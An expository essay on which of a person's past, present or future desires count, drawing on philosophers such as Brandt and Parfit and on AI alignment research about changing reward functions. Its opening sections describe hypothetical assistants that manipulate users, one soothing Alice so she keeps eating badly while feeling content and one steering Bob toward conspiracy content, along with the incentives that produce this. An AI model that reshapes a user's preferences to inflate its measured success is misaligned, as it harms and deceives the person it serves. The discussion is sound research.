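# Whose preferences count when desires change over time

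## Desires and the times at which they are held

Several theories of well-being hold that a person's life goes better the more of her desires come true. Designers of AI systems often adopt a similar aim and train a system to act as its user would prefer. But people's desires change, so anyone who adopts such a theory or aim has to specify whether to count a person's past, present or future desires, or some combination. Philosophers have argued about this question under the heading of prudence since at least the 1970s. It is harder for researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act on human preferences, because a machine that serves a person's desires can also change them.

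Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard this and help her order fast food. An assistant instructed only to satisfy Alice's preferences could defensibly refuse or place the order. If the instruction means her original preferences, it refuses. If it means her current ones, it orders. If it means both, the choice depends largely on how strongly she held each preference, and perhaps on whether a wish she had for months outweighs a twenty-minute craving. The preferences she will have next week may also count.

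In a second version of the example, the assistant's makers trained it to maximize Alice's future satisfaction. In training it learned that soothing her worries about her health raises her satisfaction more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. So it soothes her, she goes on eating badly, and she ends up truly satisfied and glad of the assistant's influence. The Alice who made the first request might have been horrified by this outcome. The assistant itself produced one of the two sets of preferences being compared. This limits the comparison with weighing different people's preferences in an election, where whoever counts the votes does not usually choose the voters' opinions.

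Apart from the assistant, Alice's case is ordinary. Bricker observes in *Prudence* that people and their values change constantly throughout their lives, so a person's idea of the good at one time may flatly conflict with her idea of it at another. He takes the claim that someone led a prudent life to be objective to the extent that her concept of the good is determinate. If that concept keeps changing, it is doubtful whether it is determinate.

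### Time held and time concerned

A desire is an attitude for or against one thing, and a preference ranks one thing above another. Alice desires health, and on some days she prefers salad to a burger. This debate is about desires for things for their own sake. If Alice wants salad only as a means to health and then learns that this salad is worse for her than the burger, she switches because her beliefs have changed, while her fundamental desire stays the same.

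Fulfilling a desire is different from feeling satisfied. *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences*, by Rønnow-Rasmussen, adopts the definition of the American moral philosopher Richard Brandt, who took fulfilment to be simply "for the desired event to occur". If Rønnow-Rasmussen wants the rhinoceros to survive and the last ones die this minute, his desire goes unfulfilled even if he never hears of it. He objects that counting only the pleasure of experiencing fulfilment would leave out too much, since he wants his daughters to be happy whether or not he will know that they are. On Brandt's definition, Alice's original desire for a healthy life stays unfulfilled in the second version of the story, however content she feels.

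The definition also separates the time at which a person has a desire from the time the desire is about. The British moral philosopher R. M. Hare labeled the combinations, which Rønnow-Rasmussen (1993) illustrates in *Logic, Facts and Representation* with his own desire to smoke. At his desk, he would like to lean back and smoke right then, which is a now-for-now preference. He knows from experience that in an hour or so he will want another cigarette, and that future desire about that future moment is then-for-then. But he may also now prefer to have the willpower to resist when the hour comes. This preference is now-for-then, and he can have it while fully expecting to want the opposite when the time arrives.

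Alice's now-for-then preference on Monday about Friday conflicts with what she wants on Friday. If she had only wanted salad on Monday for Monday and a burger on Friday for Friday, her tastes would have changed, but the assistant could have satisfied both preferences. By Friday, her Monday preference about Friday has become what Rønnow-Rasmussen calls a past-for-now preference, meaning a past preference about the present.

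Some of these conflicts are only apparent. Derek Parfit, the British philosopher whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) shaped much of this debate, pointed out that some desires are implicitly conditional on our continuing to have them. Someone who books a table for Saturday normally wants the dinner only if she still wants it then. If she no longer does, cancelling frustrates no desire. Rønnow-Rasmussen agrees that such desires exist but suspects they are rarer than Parfit believed, since having one requires a rather complicated thought. Alice's first request was not conditional in this way, because she foresaw that she might change her mind and asked the assistant to refuse her if she did.

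Hare used these labels to state what he called a requirement of prudence, that a person should give overriding weight to maximizing the satisfaction of her now-for-now and then-for-then preferences. A now-for-then preference may therefore not prevail over a then-for-then one, so Alice's preference for the burger prevails. Hare offered the rule as a simplifying assumption, partly to avoid the question of whether a long-lasting desire weighs more than a brief one, and he later said that his theory could do without it. The Swedish philosopher Ingmar Persson objected that the reason for the change matters. As Rønnow-Rasmussen reports the objection, if a person expects her later preference to rest on a narrower or more confused view of the facts than her present one, deferring to it looks like the opposite of prudence. Hare's labels record only the times of Alice's preferences, so they don't distinguish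 between her having reconsidered by Friday and her merely being hungry.

### A model in which the person changes

To find out what an AI system would do under a given reading of "satisfy her preferences", one needs a more exact description. AI researchers commonly use a Markov decision process, which has four parts: the states the world can be in, the actions open to the system, a transition rule giving the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function. The reward function attaches a number to every step, written R(s, a, s′) for a step in which action a takes the world from state s to state s′. In a video game the number can be the score. For an assistant it stands for how the user would evaluate that step. A policy is the system's rule for choosing actions, and the horizon, H, is the number of steps over which the scores add up. The best policy is the one with the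 highest expected total,

E[ R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + R(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H) ].

A standard Markov decision process has one reward function, which never changes. Carroll and colleagues drop that assumption in what they call a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. They add a set Θ of possible states of mind, with a separate reward function R_θ for each state of mind θ. The transition rule gives the joint probabilities of the next state and the next state of mind, given the current state, the current state of mind and the system's action. The system's actions can therefore change how the person will evaluate later actions. The same step can score high under R_θ and low under R_θ′.

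A state of mind, in this sense, includes everything inside a person that affects her evaluations, such as beliefs and moods as well as desires. Carroll and colleagues informally define a person's reward function as what the best available learning technique would return if someone used it today to find out how she would evaluate every possible step. Such techniques record cravings and mistakes along with settled wants, and may treat clicks as evidence that people prefer clickbait. The researchers think it odd to speak of a changed reward function when someone has just eaten breakfast and no longer wants it, or has learned a new fact. But their model doesn't separate these factors from preferences proper, because they doubt that anyone can do so reliably. Philosophers therefore need to be careful when borrowing its results, since it may represent Alice's hunger and her change of heart as the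 same event.

In their simplest case, the system can either show Bob conspiracy content at each step, which makes him a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, or do nothing, which leaves him in his natural state of mind or returns him to it. The two reward functions score the two actions as follows.

| Whose standard | Do nothing | Show conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | 10 | −100 |
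| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Each standard applies to every step, including those when Bob is in the other state of mind. Natural Bob wants the system never to show him this material, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist. The conspiracy theorist wants the system always to show it to him, even if he stops being one. Over ten steps, doing nothing scores 100 by the first standard and −1,000 by the second, which makes it the best policy by the first and the worst by the second. Constant exposure is the reverse, scoring −1,000 by the first and 1,000 by the second.

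Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous when no single policy is best by every reward function the person could reach. A reward function counts even if the person never comes to hold it, provided that some policy could bring it about, so the conspiracy theorist's reward function makes the case ambiguous even if nobody ever shows Bob a video. Reward functions can assign different scores without creating ambiguity, as long as they share a best policy. If the conspiracy theorist gave 5 to doing nothing and 0 to the videos, his scores would still differ from natural Bob's, but doing nothing would be best for both and the case would be unambiguous. The ambiguity in Bob's case therefore depends on the particular numbers, as the researchers acknowledge.

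### Influence and the comparison with doing nothing

In the second version of Alice's story, it seems natural to say that the assistant influenced her. But her preferences might have drifted without any assistant, so this claim needs a baseline for comparison. Carroll and colleagues suppose that the system always has the option of doing nothing, and they call the policy that takes this option at every step the inaction policy. Under this policy, each possible sequence of the person's states of mind, θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on, has some probability. This probability distribution is the inaction baseline, which they call the natural reward evolution. A policy influences the person if it leads to a different distribution.

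Suppose that Alice, left alone, has a 30 per cent chance of giving up on healthy food within the year. An assistant that raises the chance to 80 per cent influences her, and so does one that lowers it to 5 per cent, even if it only holds her to what she said in January. Influence is measured against how she would probably have developed without the assistant, which may differ from where she started, so keeping her as she is can also count as influence. The word implies no blame, since a good teacher influences pupils in this sense. The researchers concede that it may not be possible to specify "doing nothing" for a real product.

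An objective, meaning a way of scoring what happens, has an influence incentive when every policy that scores best by it influences the person. If even one of the best policies leaves her development as it would have been, there is no incentive in this sense, though training might still produce a best policy that does influence her. The definition does not refer to intentions, so the incentive is present whenever changing Alice is part of whatever scores best, even if the system has learned nothing that deserves to be called a plan to change her.

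### Why a fuller description does not settle the matter

Including a person's state of mind in the state of the world does not by itself settle whose preferences count. It does allow a return to the ordinary model, with a single reward function over the enlarged state, but Carroll and colleagues find that this can mean one of two things. It may mean that each step is scored according to the person's state of mind at that step. This answers the question, but the answer is contestable, because a step may begin in one state of mind and end in another, and the enlarged description doesn't explain why the score should come from the earlier one. Or it may specify no particular scoring, which leaves the question open.

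They also prove a general result. For any rule that scores a whole history of states, states of mind and actions, one can build an ordinary decision process with the same best policies. Each state in that process contains the full history so far, and the reward is zero until the last step, when it equals the score of that history. This works equally well for a rule that follows Alice's Monday preferences and for one that follows her Friday preferences. Being able to write the problem with a single fixed reward function is therefore no evidence for any of the answers.

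Carroll and colleagues also describe a case with exactly the same numbers and transitions as Bob's, in which an AI personal trainer's nudges take the place of the conspiracy videos. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and the trainer can either nudge her to exercise, which energizes her, or leave her alone. Tired Diana does not want nudges, but energized Diana does, even for the times when she is tired. Many people will feel that the trainer should nudge Diana and that the other system should leave Bob alone. If both judgements are right, no rule that uses only the formal structure can get both cases right, because it has to treat them alike. One could reply that the model should include whatever makes the difference, for instance how each change came about. The researchers accept that their argument relies partly on the model's incompleteness, but answer that in practice nobody will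 manage to elicit and represent everything relevant. The argument is thus strong against a general-purpose scoring rule for thinly described cases, but weaker against the idea that a sufficiently rich description would contain the answer.

An assistant could take Alice's changing preferences into account in several ways. It could score every step by the preferences she had at the start, by those she has at the end, or by those she has at that step; these are the initial-reward, final-reward and real-time-reward objectives. It could look only one step ahead. It could judge her whole future by the desires she has at the time of choosing, or add up her desires from all times, including the past, weighted by strength. It could go by the preferences she would have developed without it, or serve her current preferences without disturbing that development. It could treat one state of mind as authoritative,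 or act only when no state of mind she might reach would judge the result worse than inaction. Brandt drew a more drastic conclusion, that because desires change, there is nothing definite to maximize.

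## Brandt's argument that changing desires leave nothing definite to maximize

In 1966 Brandt published a defence of the view that welfare consists in the satisfaction of desires, a view he later attacked. In "Two Concepts of Utility", his chapter in *The Limits of Utilitarianism* (1982), he compares it with the older view that welfare is happiness. Utilitarians judge acts by how much welfare they produce, so they need an account of welfare that determines which of two acts produces more. Brandt sets aside the practical difficulties of measurement and asks whether, on each view, someone with complete information could work out the answer.

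Brandt thinks someone could do this for happiness. On his account, a person enjoys an experience when it makes her want to continue it for its own sake, and the more strongly she wants this, the greater her enjoyment. To choose between acts A and B, one works out how much happier she would be after one than after the other at every future moment. If these differences are plotted over her lifetime, with those favoring A above a line and those favoring B below it, the act with the larger area on its side produces more happiness. One may need to know her desires to predict how happy she will be, but one adds up only the happiness.

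Brandt then grants the desire theorist equally full information. Suppose we know everything a person wants for its own sake at every moment of her life, and can put a number on the strength of each desire. For Brandt, a desire is a standing tendency, for instance to act in ways that would bring something about, or to be pleased on hearing that it will happen. A person can therefore have many desires at once without thinking of any of them, and an unfulfilled desire makes her unhappy only if she thinks of it.

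Brandt notes in a parenthesis that an act may itself change a person's desires, as when someone starts another person on morphine. He says we should presumably then use the desires she would have after the act and count the change among its consequences, since she may also have desires about which desires to have. He does not discuss this further, though Alice's assistant raises the same difficulty.

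Brandt's main premise is that desires change a great deal. Children stop wanting to be airline pilots and later want families. People take up Greek and lose interest before they have mastered it. Hunger comes and goes, and old people may wish they had lived differently. The strength of a desire depends on the date, so an instruction to satisfy the strongest desires is incomplete until someone says which dates count. He concludes that no way of completing it is plausible.

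### The lexicon and the bicycle

Brandt tests the possible rules on the choice of a present for his son's twentieth birthday, either a Greek lexicon or a ten-speed bicycle, which cost about the same. From the age of six to eighteen, the son's desire for a bicycle has strength 10 and his desire for a lexicon has strength 0. From nineteen until some time after twenty, his desire for the lexicon is 15 and his desire for the bicycle is 5. After that, his desire for the lexicon drops to 1 and his desire for the bicycle stays at 5.

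Brandt leaves the sums to the reader. If only the son's desires on his birthday count, the lexicon wins by 15 to 5. If his desires are added up over his whole life, the bicycle wins easily, because it gains about 130 points (strength times years) before he turns nineteen. If only the years from the birthday onwards count, the result depends on how long his interest in Greek lasts. For example, if it ends when he turns twenty-one, the lexicon is 10 points ahead at that point, but its lead shrinks by 4 a year, so the bicycle overtakes it before he is twenty-four.

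Brandt objects to each rule. If we add up desires over the whole life, the value of a present depends on how long the son had wanted it, even if he hardly ever thought about it. Brandt calls this artificial, though he grants that a present seems better justified if the son is glad for five years, rather than a day, that he received it.

A desire theorist has trouble explaining why past desires should be left out. Leaving them out is simpler and looks like common sense, since nobody plans today around what he wanted ten years ago, except as evidence of what he wants now. A happiness theorist has a good reason to leave out past happiness, because no act can now change it. But a past desire about the present can still be fulfilled, if fulfilment only means that the desired event occurs. Brandt borrows from Parfit and the philosopher James Griffin the case of a sceptic who for most of his life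 wants no priest at his deathbed, but weakens at the end, as he feared he would, and asks for one. Anyone who ignores past desires will send for the priest, and Brandt expects some people to be uncomfortable with that.

The rule that Brandt thinks would attract the most sympathy in practice counts only the desires held at the time of the decision, so the giver adopts the recipient's priorities as they stand. Brandt objects with the case of a couple who badly want an expensive wedding, both when they decide on it and on the day, but wish ever afterwards that they had spent the money on something durable. A rule that ignores years of regret is hard to accept. Letting the desires held at the end of life decide is no better. Someone may be glad of a gift for decades and then, on his deathbed, wish intensely that he had lived a spartan life of study. Brandt doubts that this shows the gift was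 a mistake.

### The turn to happiness

Brandt suggests that "the despised happiness theory" is perhaps "not so bad after all". He gives three considerations in its favour. It agrees with the many philosophers who have thought that only experiences are worth having for their own sake. It is clear and fairly simple. And he believed, on psychological evidence, that every desire for a thing for its own sake originates in some pleasant experience. This last point is weak, because even if all our desires began in pleasure, we could now want other things. Brandt himself observes that people strive for status and achievement that bring them little enjoyment. He says that someone may prefer a successful life to a happy one, and be right that they are different. Anyone who thinks that such a person is worse off with the happy life will find the happiness theory hard to accept, however well it deals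 with desires that change over time.

The date of Brandt's change of mind is less clear than later accounts suggest. Heathwood's *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism* (2006) describes him as defending the desire theory in chapter 6 of *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) and criticizing it by 1982, but other evidence suggests he changed his mind earlier. When Brandt mentions in 1982 that he once defended the theory, he cites the 1966 paper, not the book. *The Utilitarian Ethics of R. B. Brandt* (1993), a review article, refers readers to chapter 13 of the 1979 book for more on his happiness theory. Rønnow-Rasmussen cites page 250 of the book on whether a desire's duration matters, which is one of the difficulties Brandt presses in 1982.

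Chapter 6 may have had a different purpose. Velleman (1988) discusses Brandt's proposal as a reform of language, in which "good" would come to mean what a person would rationally desire. Someone can propose this reform and still hold that benevolent people should promote happiness. Heathwood instead reads the book as presenting a version of the desire theory that counts the desires a person would have if fully informed. The evidence against this reading is indirect, but it suggests that Brandt had already moved towards the happiness theory by the time the book appeared.

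### A birthday scored by four rules

Heathwood's example shows how much the rules can differ. A man has always wanted rock and roll at his fiftieth birthday party. A week before the party his taste changes, and from then on he wants the music at that party to be easy listening, even after the party is over.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Ruth has wanted rock since she turned ten, with strength 6. One week before she turns fifty, that desire is replaced by an equally strong one for easy listening, which lasts until she dies at eighty. She never wants both at once. Her brother has to book the band four weeks ahead, and he already knows all this.

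| Which desires count | Rock | Easy listening | Better music |
|---|---|---|---|
| All her life, strength × years | about 240 | about 180 | Rock |
| From the booking onwards, strength × years | about 0.3 | about 180 | Easy listening |
| Those she has when he books | 6 | 0 | Rock |
| Those she has on the day | 0 | 6 | Easy listening |

The verdicts split evenly even though nobody disputes any fact about Ruth. The first verdict also depends on how long she lives, which has no obvious bearing on a party. She wanted rock for forty years, so if she lives past ninety, she will have wanted easy listening for longer. Whether her brother chose well when she was fifty would depend on whether she dies at eighty-five or ninety-five. The third verdict changes if he can put off the booking until three days before the party.

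The brother has to defend multiplying by years as well as his choice of which dates to count. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, reports that most desire theorists agree that stronger desires matter more, but that there is less agreement on whether longer ones do. Bostrom, in *Desire, Time, and Ethical Weight*, points out that someone who cares only about her present desires avoids the question, since she can tell by introspection how strong they are. But anyone who wants to maximize the satisfaction of all her desires has to compare desires of different dates and durations.

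In the party case Heathwood thinks that rock would be a mistake, because a theory that recommends it implies that we should "force-feed people things they no longer want". This counts against adding up desires over the whole life, and might suggest that only present desires matter. His next case is meant to block that conclusion. Suppose he wants to play pushpin, a simple children's game, but the desire will last only one more day, and for the rest of his life he will want poetry. Someone who had to give him one or the other permanently would not benefit him by choosing pushpin, because his desire for it would end after a day and the gift would last for decades.

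A defender of present desires could answer that the man also wants, now, that his later tastes should be served. If he does, his present desires favour poetry. Brandt anticipated this reply. Once the man's present desires include a desire for the most satisfaction over his whole life, he has to decide which of his desires count towards that total, which is the question the rule was supposed to avoid. The narrower wish that each later day should go as he then prefers avoids the regress, but it is already one answer to that question.

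### Whether informed desires would be stable

Brandt based his argument on people's actual desires, for simplicity. Murphy (1999) finds a consensus among desire theorists that well-being depends instead on what a person would want in some ideal situation. The economist John Harsanyi, whom Brandt quotes, counted a person's "true" preferences, those she would have after careful reflection and with all the relevant information. If these never changed, it would not matter when she held her actual desires. A small child's career plans would not count, because children know little about careers, and Brandt allows that one could say fear had distorted the dying sceptic's last wish.

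This probably handles many ordinary cases, but it doesn't handle Ruth's. She already knows what both kinds of music sound like, and she stops liking rock without learning anything new. Heathwood says that a fully informed person can coherently change what she wants for its own sake, and he complains that desire theorists bring in ideal desires whenever an objection comes up. Information alone gives no reason to expect desires to be stable, so stability would have to be an extra assumption.

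Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes a case that makes the problem worse. A woman deciding whether to marry knows that if she marries she will prefer being unmarried, and that if she stays single she will prefer being married. She already has the information one would most want her to have, but it doesn't settle which is better for her, because what she knows is that she will prefer whichever option she didn't choose.

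Even stable informed desires might not be worth satisfying. Heathwood quotes Griffin's remark that he might have a taste for caviar if he appreciated it fully, but that it would be no favour to give him some now. Similarly, if full knowledge of music would give Ruth a permanent preference for string quartets, all four rules would select string quartets for her party, though she does not want to hear them there.

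### A missing rule or a missing meaning

Brandt's argument, on its strongest reading, is that "the most satisfaction" has no meaning when desires change. The table counts against this, because each row specifies which desires count and how to weigh them, and each gives a definite answer. Brandt's own claim in 1982 is more modest. He says there is "no plausible way" of deciding which act satisfies desires most. The editors of the collection say in their introduction to the chapter that satisfying the desires one has at the time of each decision may well be a coherent programme, and that Brandt's doubts concern its plausibility and its use by utilitarians.

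Brandt's argument does show that even complete facts about a person's desires don't determine which rule to use when those desires change. Ruth's brother knows everything about her desires and still doesn't know what to book. Anyone who says that an act or a machine should satisfy a person's desires as far as possible has to add a rule and defend it on other grounds.

Brandt reaches his further claim, that no rule is defensible, by eliminating candidate rules, so the claim is only as good as his list of rules and his objections to them. The list has at least one gap. He says that it does not seem plausible to ignore past desires "altogether", but Rønnow-Rasmussen notes that he never explains what smaller weight they might have. Heathwood replies to Brandt with the rule that a person benefits only when she wants something and gets it at the same time, which selects easy listening for the party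 and poetry over pushpin. Brandt had already considered a very similar rule, which counts only the desires held when the event occurs, and for a lasting good like the lexicon he suggests averaging their strength over the whole time the son owns it. The dispute with Heathwood is therefore about whether Brandt's objections to this rule succeed.

Some of Brandt's objections also apply to the happiness theory, which he preferred. He objected to judging the wedding by the couple's desires on the day because this ignores their later wishes. But the happiness theory ignores them too, unless the couple feel regret. Brandt admits that if someone never thinks back on an event, the regret she would have felt does not make it any worse.

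The happiness theory also needs a rule about when a preference counts. The philosopher Robert McNaughton had proposed that one experience is happier than another if the person prefers it for its own sake, but he did not say when she has to prefer it. Brandt replied that such preferences are unstable, since seasickness seems less awful when one is planning the next voyage than it did on board. So he ranked experiences by how strongly the person wants them while having them. This seems sensible, but it is the same kind of choice as the brother's, and it makes happiness definite in the same way that a counting rule makes satisfaction definite. Brandt could answer that his choice is less arbitrary because, in enjoyment, the wanting and the thing wanted occur at the same time, but if that is a merit, Heathwood's rule has it too.

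The need for such a rule does not prove that a good one exists. Bricker describes a man who achieves every goal he set himself in youth and looks back on his life in old age with disgust. Bricker argues that, under our notion of prudence, we evaluate a life as a whole, so we must be able to determine what the man's good is, whatever he thought at different ages. This gives us a reason to keep looking for a rule, but someone convinced by Brandt could reply that our notion of prudence requires a definite good that the man does not have.

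Brandt suggested that desire theorists could apply their theory only where the relevant desires are roughly stable, and there use the desires held at the time of the decision. He thought they might claim that such cases are the most common and the most important, and this may well be true of choices about presents and dinners. But the restriction is a poor rule for an assistant that can influence its user, because the assistant could make her desires stable by keeping her from changing her mind.

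## The view that desires of every time count, including past ones

Ruth's brother could avoid favouring any date by counting her desires from all times equally. A desire would then matter according to its strength, and perhaps its duration, whether Ruth has it now, has lost it or has yet to acquire it. Philosophers call the claim behind this rule temporal neutrality. Ordinary ideas about prudence seem to support the rule, though Brandt found it artificial. For example, people with no toothache go to the dentist because of what they will want later. Dale Dorsey, in *Prudence and past selves* (2018), treats it as a platitude that a person should accept a small loss now for a larger benefit later. Thomas Nagel, in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), argued that a reason someone will have in the future can be a reason for her now.

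If next year's desires count even though Ruth does not have them yet, it is hard to see why last year's should not count just because she no longer has them. Bricker treats past and future desires alike. In his example of a most prudent life, the person always did what would best coordinate and satisfy his past, present and future desires.

A past desire about the present can still be fulfilled. So, as Brandt saw, only those who care about happiness can dismiss past desires on the ground that the past is over. Desire theorists seldom discuss past desires, apart from the last wishes of the dead. Parfit (1984) suggests that this may be because the question cannot arise on some versions of the older happiness theory.

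Temporal neutrality allows a desire to weigh less because it is weaker or because the person regrets having it. Some desires are also conditional on still having them later, such as wanting dinner on Saturday only if one still wants it then, and these stop counting once the person loses them. Parfit thinks that many of the desires we expect to bring us satisfaction are like this. If Ruth wanted rock at her party only on the assumption that she would still like it, the 240 points from her first fifty years no longer count, and the neutral rule selects easy listening.

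Some desires are not conditional on our continuing to have them. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger on a train who tells him about her ambitions. By the end of the journey he strongly wants her to succeed, though he knows they will never meet again and the desire will not last. He wants her to succeed even if he has stopped caring by then.

### Venice and the poet

Parfit tests the neutral view on a larger desire of this kind. He imagines that for fifty years his two strongest desires are that Venice be saved and that he be one of its saviours, and that he makes regular payments to a preservation fund. He would say that he wants these things even if he later stops caring about them. Then, with only a few years to live, he develops a new passion and does stop caring. If each old desire had strength 8 for fifty years, the two contribute 800 points, while a new passion of strength 10 that lasts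 five years contributes 50. Anyone who thinks that he should do whatever best fulfils the desires of his whole life, and who counts both strength and duration, has to conclude that it would be irrational for him to stop paying, even though he no longer wants to pay and never will again.

Parfit expects defenders of the neutral view to be embarrassed that it counts old desires, and to look for a reason to ignore them that does not depend on their date. They might say that someone who once wanted to save Venice can disregard that desire if he has changed his mind about what is worth wanting and now rejects the judgement behind it. Parfit finds this plausible, except where we regard the change of mind as a corruption. But if this reason is good enough, it also justifies ignoring future desires that rest on judgements he now rejects.

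Parfit quotes Nagel's example of a young man who values sex, spontaneity, frequent risks and strong emotions, but believes that in twenty years he will value security, status, wealth and tranquillity. If he treats all these values as preferences with equal claims, he has to keep open the paths to respectability. Parfit adds that he should not sign a petition that might seriously embarrass his conservative middle-aged self, unless an impartial calculation favours signing. He may give his later values less weight because he might never acquire them, but not because he thinks them contemptible. Parfit considers this indefensible and perhaps even logically impossible, since the young man would have to give equal weight to what he believes justified and what he believes worthless. Parfit concludes that people must give priority to the values they now accept, and he uses this as one of his grounds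 for the present-aim theory.

The young man might expect to grow wiser with age. Parfit answers that if the young man can predict a particular change of view and thinks the later view will be better justified, he has in effect already changed his mind. The young man might also wonder why his present convictions should be more reliable than those he had at twenty or will have at sixty. Parfit takes this doubt seriously, but argues that it supports more than neutrality across one's own life. If the young man should not trust his values merely because he has them now, he should not trust them merely because they are his, and he ought to give equal weight to the values of everyone who is as likely to be right as he is. On this argument, being neutral between the times of one's own life is an unstable halfway position between following one's present values and being neutral between all people.

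This argument applies only to desires based on judgements that can be better or worse justified. Someone who thinks all values are mere preferences can accept the impartial calculation, however strange it looks to the young man.

Many desires also disappear without any change of judgement. Parfit will stop caring about the stranger on the train without deciding that her success matters less. People can care strongly about only a few of the many things worth caring about, and their concern shifts from one to another. In his main example, Parfit most wanted to be a poet from the age of seven to twenty-four. He knew that other careers might tempt him, and he wanted to be a poet even if he later wanted something else. He no longer wants to write poems, though he thinks poetry is as worthwhile as ever.

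On the neutral view, Parfit has a strong reason to write poems now, because for seventeen years this was his strongest desire. He says that most of us would find this hard to believe. He uses the example to pose a dilemma for anyone who thinks that reason requires us to serve our desires over a whole life, without trying to prove that he has no such reason. Such a person can accept that Parfit should try to write poems, or can deny it and admit that it matters when someone has a desire. It is then hard to explain why future desires should have the same weight as present ones, since future desires, like past ones, are not desires the person has now.

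The Venice Fund tests the neutral view better than the poet example does. Poems that Parfit forced himself to write might not make him the poet he had wanted to be, so writing them might not fulfil his old desire. A payment to the fund protects Venice however little the donor cares. Defenders of the neutral view can say that this is the kind of act they meant to support, and that it seems strange only because we seldom meet people whose strongest desires for fifty years have vanished.

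### Never, always or sometimes

Rønnow-Rasmussen asks the same question about preference-utilitarianism, the theory that we should maximize the fulfilment of everyone's preferences. The theory covers other people's past preferences as well as one's own. In his sense, we treat two preferences on a par when we let only their strength decide which to fulfil if we cannot fulfil both. He considers whether we should never, always or sometimes treat past preferences about the present on a par with present ones, and finds each answer unsatisfactory.

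One argument that past preferences never count would be that they can no longer be fulfilled, because fulfilment is a relation between a preference and its object, and the preference has ceased to exist. Rønnow-Rasmussen replies that there would then be little point in wanting now to give money to Oxfam later, even if one has by then become too selfish to want to. People do have such wishes, and we understand what it would be to fulfil them. A better argument would be that only the pleasure of experiencing fulfilment has value. He rejects this because it leaves out desires like wanting his daughters to be happy. It also cannot explain why pleasure from a fulfilled preference should count when other pleasure does not. Anyone who counts both kinds of pleasure has abandoned pure preference-utilitarianism.

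The view that desires of every time count faces a problem in a case that Rønnow-Rasmussen discusses. Tom is deciding whether to sell the house he inherited from his parents, and he is indifferent. His sister once strongly opposed selling their childhood home, but she recently changed her mind and now shows some interest in a sale. Her old preference was stronger than her new one, so if only strength matters, Tom should keep the house. Rønnow-Rasmussen sets aside any obligation Tom may have towards her and any benefit from a general practice of respecting past wishes. He suspects that most people would still hesitate to accept this verdict. It troubles him that the sister might feel frustrated for the sake of a preference she no longer has.

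This may show less than it seems to, because the objection could be to disappointing her, regardless of when she had each desire. Suppose she has moved abroad and will never hear what became of the house. Then nobody will be disappointed whatever Tom does, and it is less obvious that her present mild interest should override her former strong one. Rønnow-Rasmussen concedes in a note that he is less sure about conflicts between a past preference and a present one that is not about the person's own experiences.

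In Rønnow-Rasmussen's other, deliberately fantastic case against "always", someone has to choose which of two worlds will go on existing. One contains beings whose preferences for pleasure, or for experiences in a broad sense, are satisfied. In the other, all the beings have died, but the things they wanted to exist do exist. If the preferences of the dead are stronger in total, "always" implies that the person should choose the lifeless world, which he finds counter-intuitive.

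A desire theorist could make this result less extreme by counting only desires about a person's own life, which Parfit calls the Success Theory. On this theory, a flood that destroys Venice after a man's death is not bad for him merely because he wanted the city to survive. If he had spent fifty years working to save it, the flood would make his life's work futile, and so his life would have gone less well. Parfit thinks both this last claim and its denial are defensible. If the claim is accepted, the empty world would lose most of its score but keep the points for successful life's work, which might still be a large total with enough dead people.

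The remaining possibility is that past preferences count sometimes, or count for less. Leaving out the conditional ones still leaves others that conflict with present preferences. Giving past preferences less weight, as Brandt did without explanation, needs a justification. Rønnow-Rasmussen considers letting them count only when fulfilling them frustrates no present preference. Tom could then sell the house, but if his sister had become indifferent, he would have a reason to keep it. Rønnow-Rasmussen rejects this proposal because he accepts the British philosopher G. E. Moore's view that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on its own nature. If fulfilling a past preference has intrinsic value when nothing competes with it, it has the same value when something does.

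Desire theorists do not have to accept Moore's view. They could hold that the value of fulfilling a wish depends on its relation to what the person now wants. But counting past desires would then have little practical effect. Almost any use of time or money competes with some present desire, so the Venice Fund, for example, would never receive another payment.

Rønnow-Rasmussen also sketches a view on which fulfilling each kind of preference has a different kind of value, and one judges every case on its merits. He doubts that a utilitarian could adopt this view, because it gives up the idea that there is only one kind of value to maximize. He thinks that giving past preferences no value perhaps fits our intuitions best, but that the principles that would justify this also exclude preferences we care about. He concludes that preference-utilitarianism has a serious unsolved problem.

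### What a person might owe her former selves

Dorsey defends past selves on different grounds. He argues in *Prudence and past selves* that a person can benefit her past self in at least two ways, and that traditional accounts of prudence cannot easily accommodate this. He opposes accounts on which prudence makes a single uniform demand. He has also argued, roughly, that a person who expects her future self to cooperate with her present projects owes similar treatment to her past self's projects. The young Parfit, who wanted to be a poet whatever he later came to want, expected this kind of cooperation. The argument applies more naturally to projects than to cravings, since nobody expects her future self to cooperate with a passing wish for a cigarette. It is therefore narrower than temporal neutrality. It gives some reason to continue a project, but does not imply that past desires must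 count as much as present ones.

*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) has the most detailed proposal about how much past desires should weigh. It discusses a version of the dying sceptic from Brandt's chapter, whom Pettigrew calls Bill. Many people take their discomfort with sending for the priest as evidence that past values matter, but Pettigrew thinks Bill probably still has his atheist values and is merely tempted to act against them, so his present values already explain why he should not call the priest. Pettigrew contrasts him with Brenda, an atheist who sincerely converts when Michelangelo's *Pietà* moves her on a trip to the Vatican. A car accident on the way home leaves her dying, and she asks for a priest. We are much more inclined to accept her request, though she too is going against the values of a lifetime.

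Pettigrew finds better evidence in cases where someone made sacrifices. Roshni's grandmother worked long hours to pay for the education of Roshni's mother, and later gave up her own interests to teach Roshni. After the grandmother's death, Roshni leans slightly against going to university but knows that her grandmother wanted her to go. If this leads her to go, few people would say that she had made a mistake. Blandine wanted for years to be a musician, and practised and studied when she would have liked to see her friends. Two weeks ago she lost this ambition and decided to study physics. Now friends invite her to join a band, and a university offers her a place. Pettigrew argues that she may give some weight to her former values, because the past selves who held them made the sacrifices that earned her the band's invitation.

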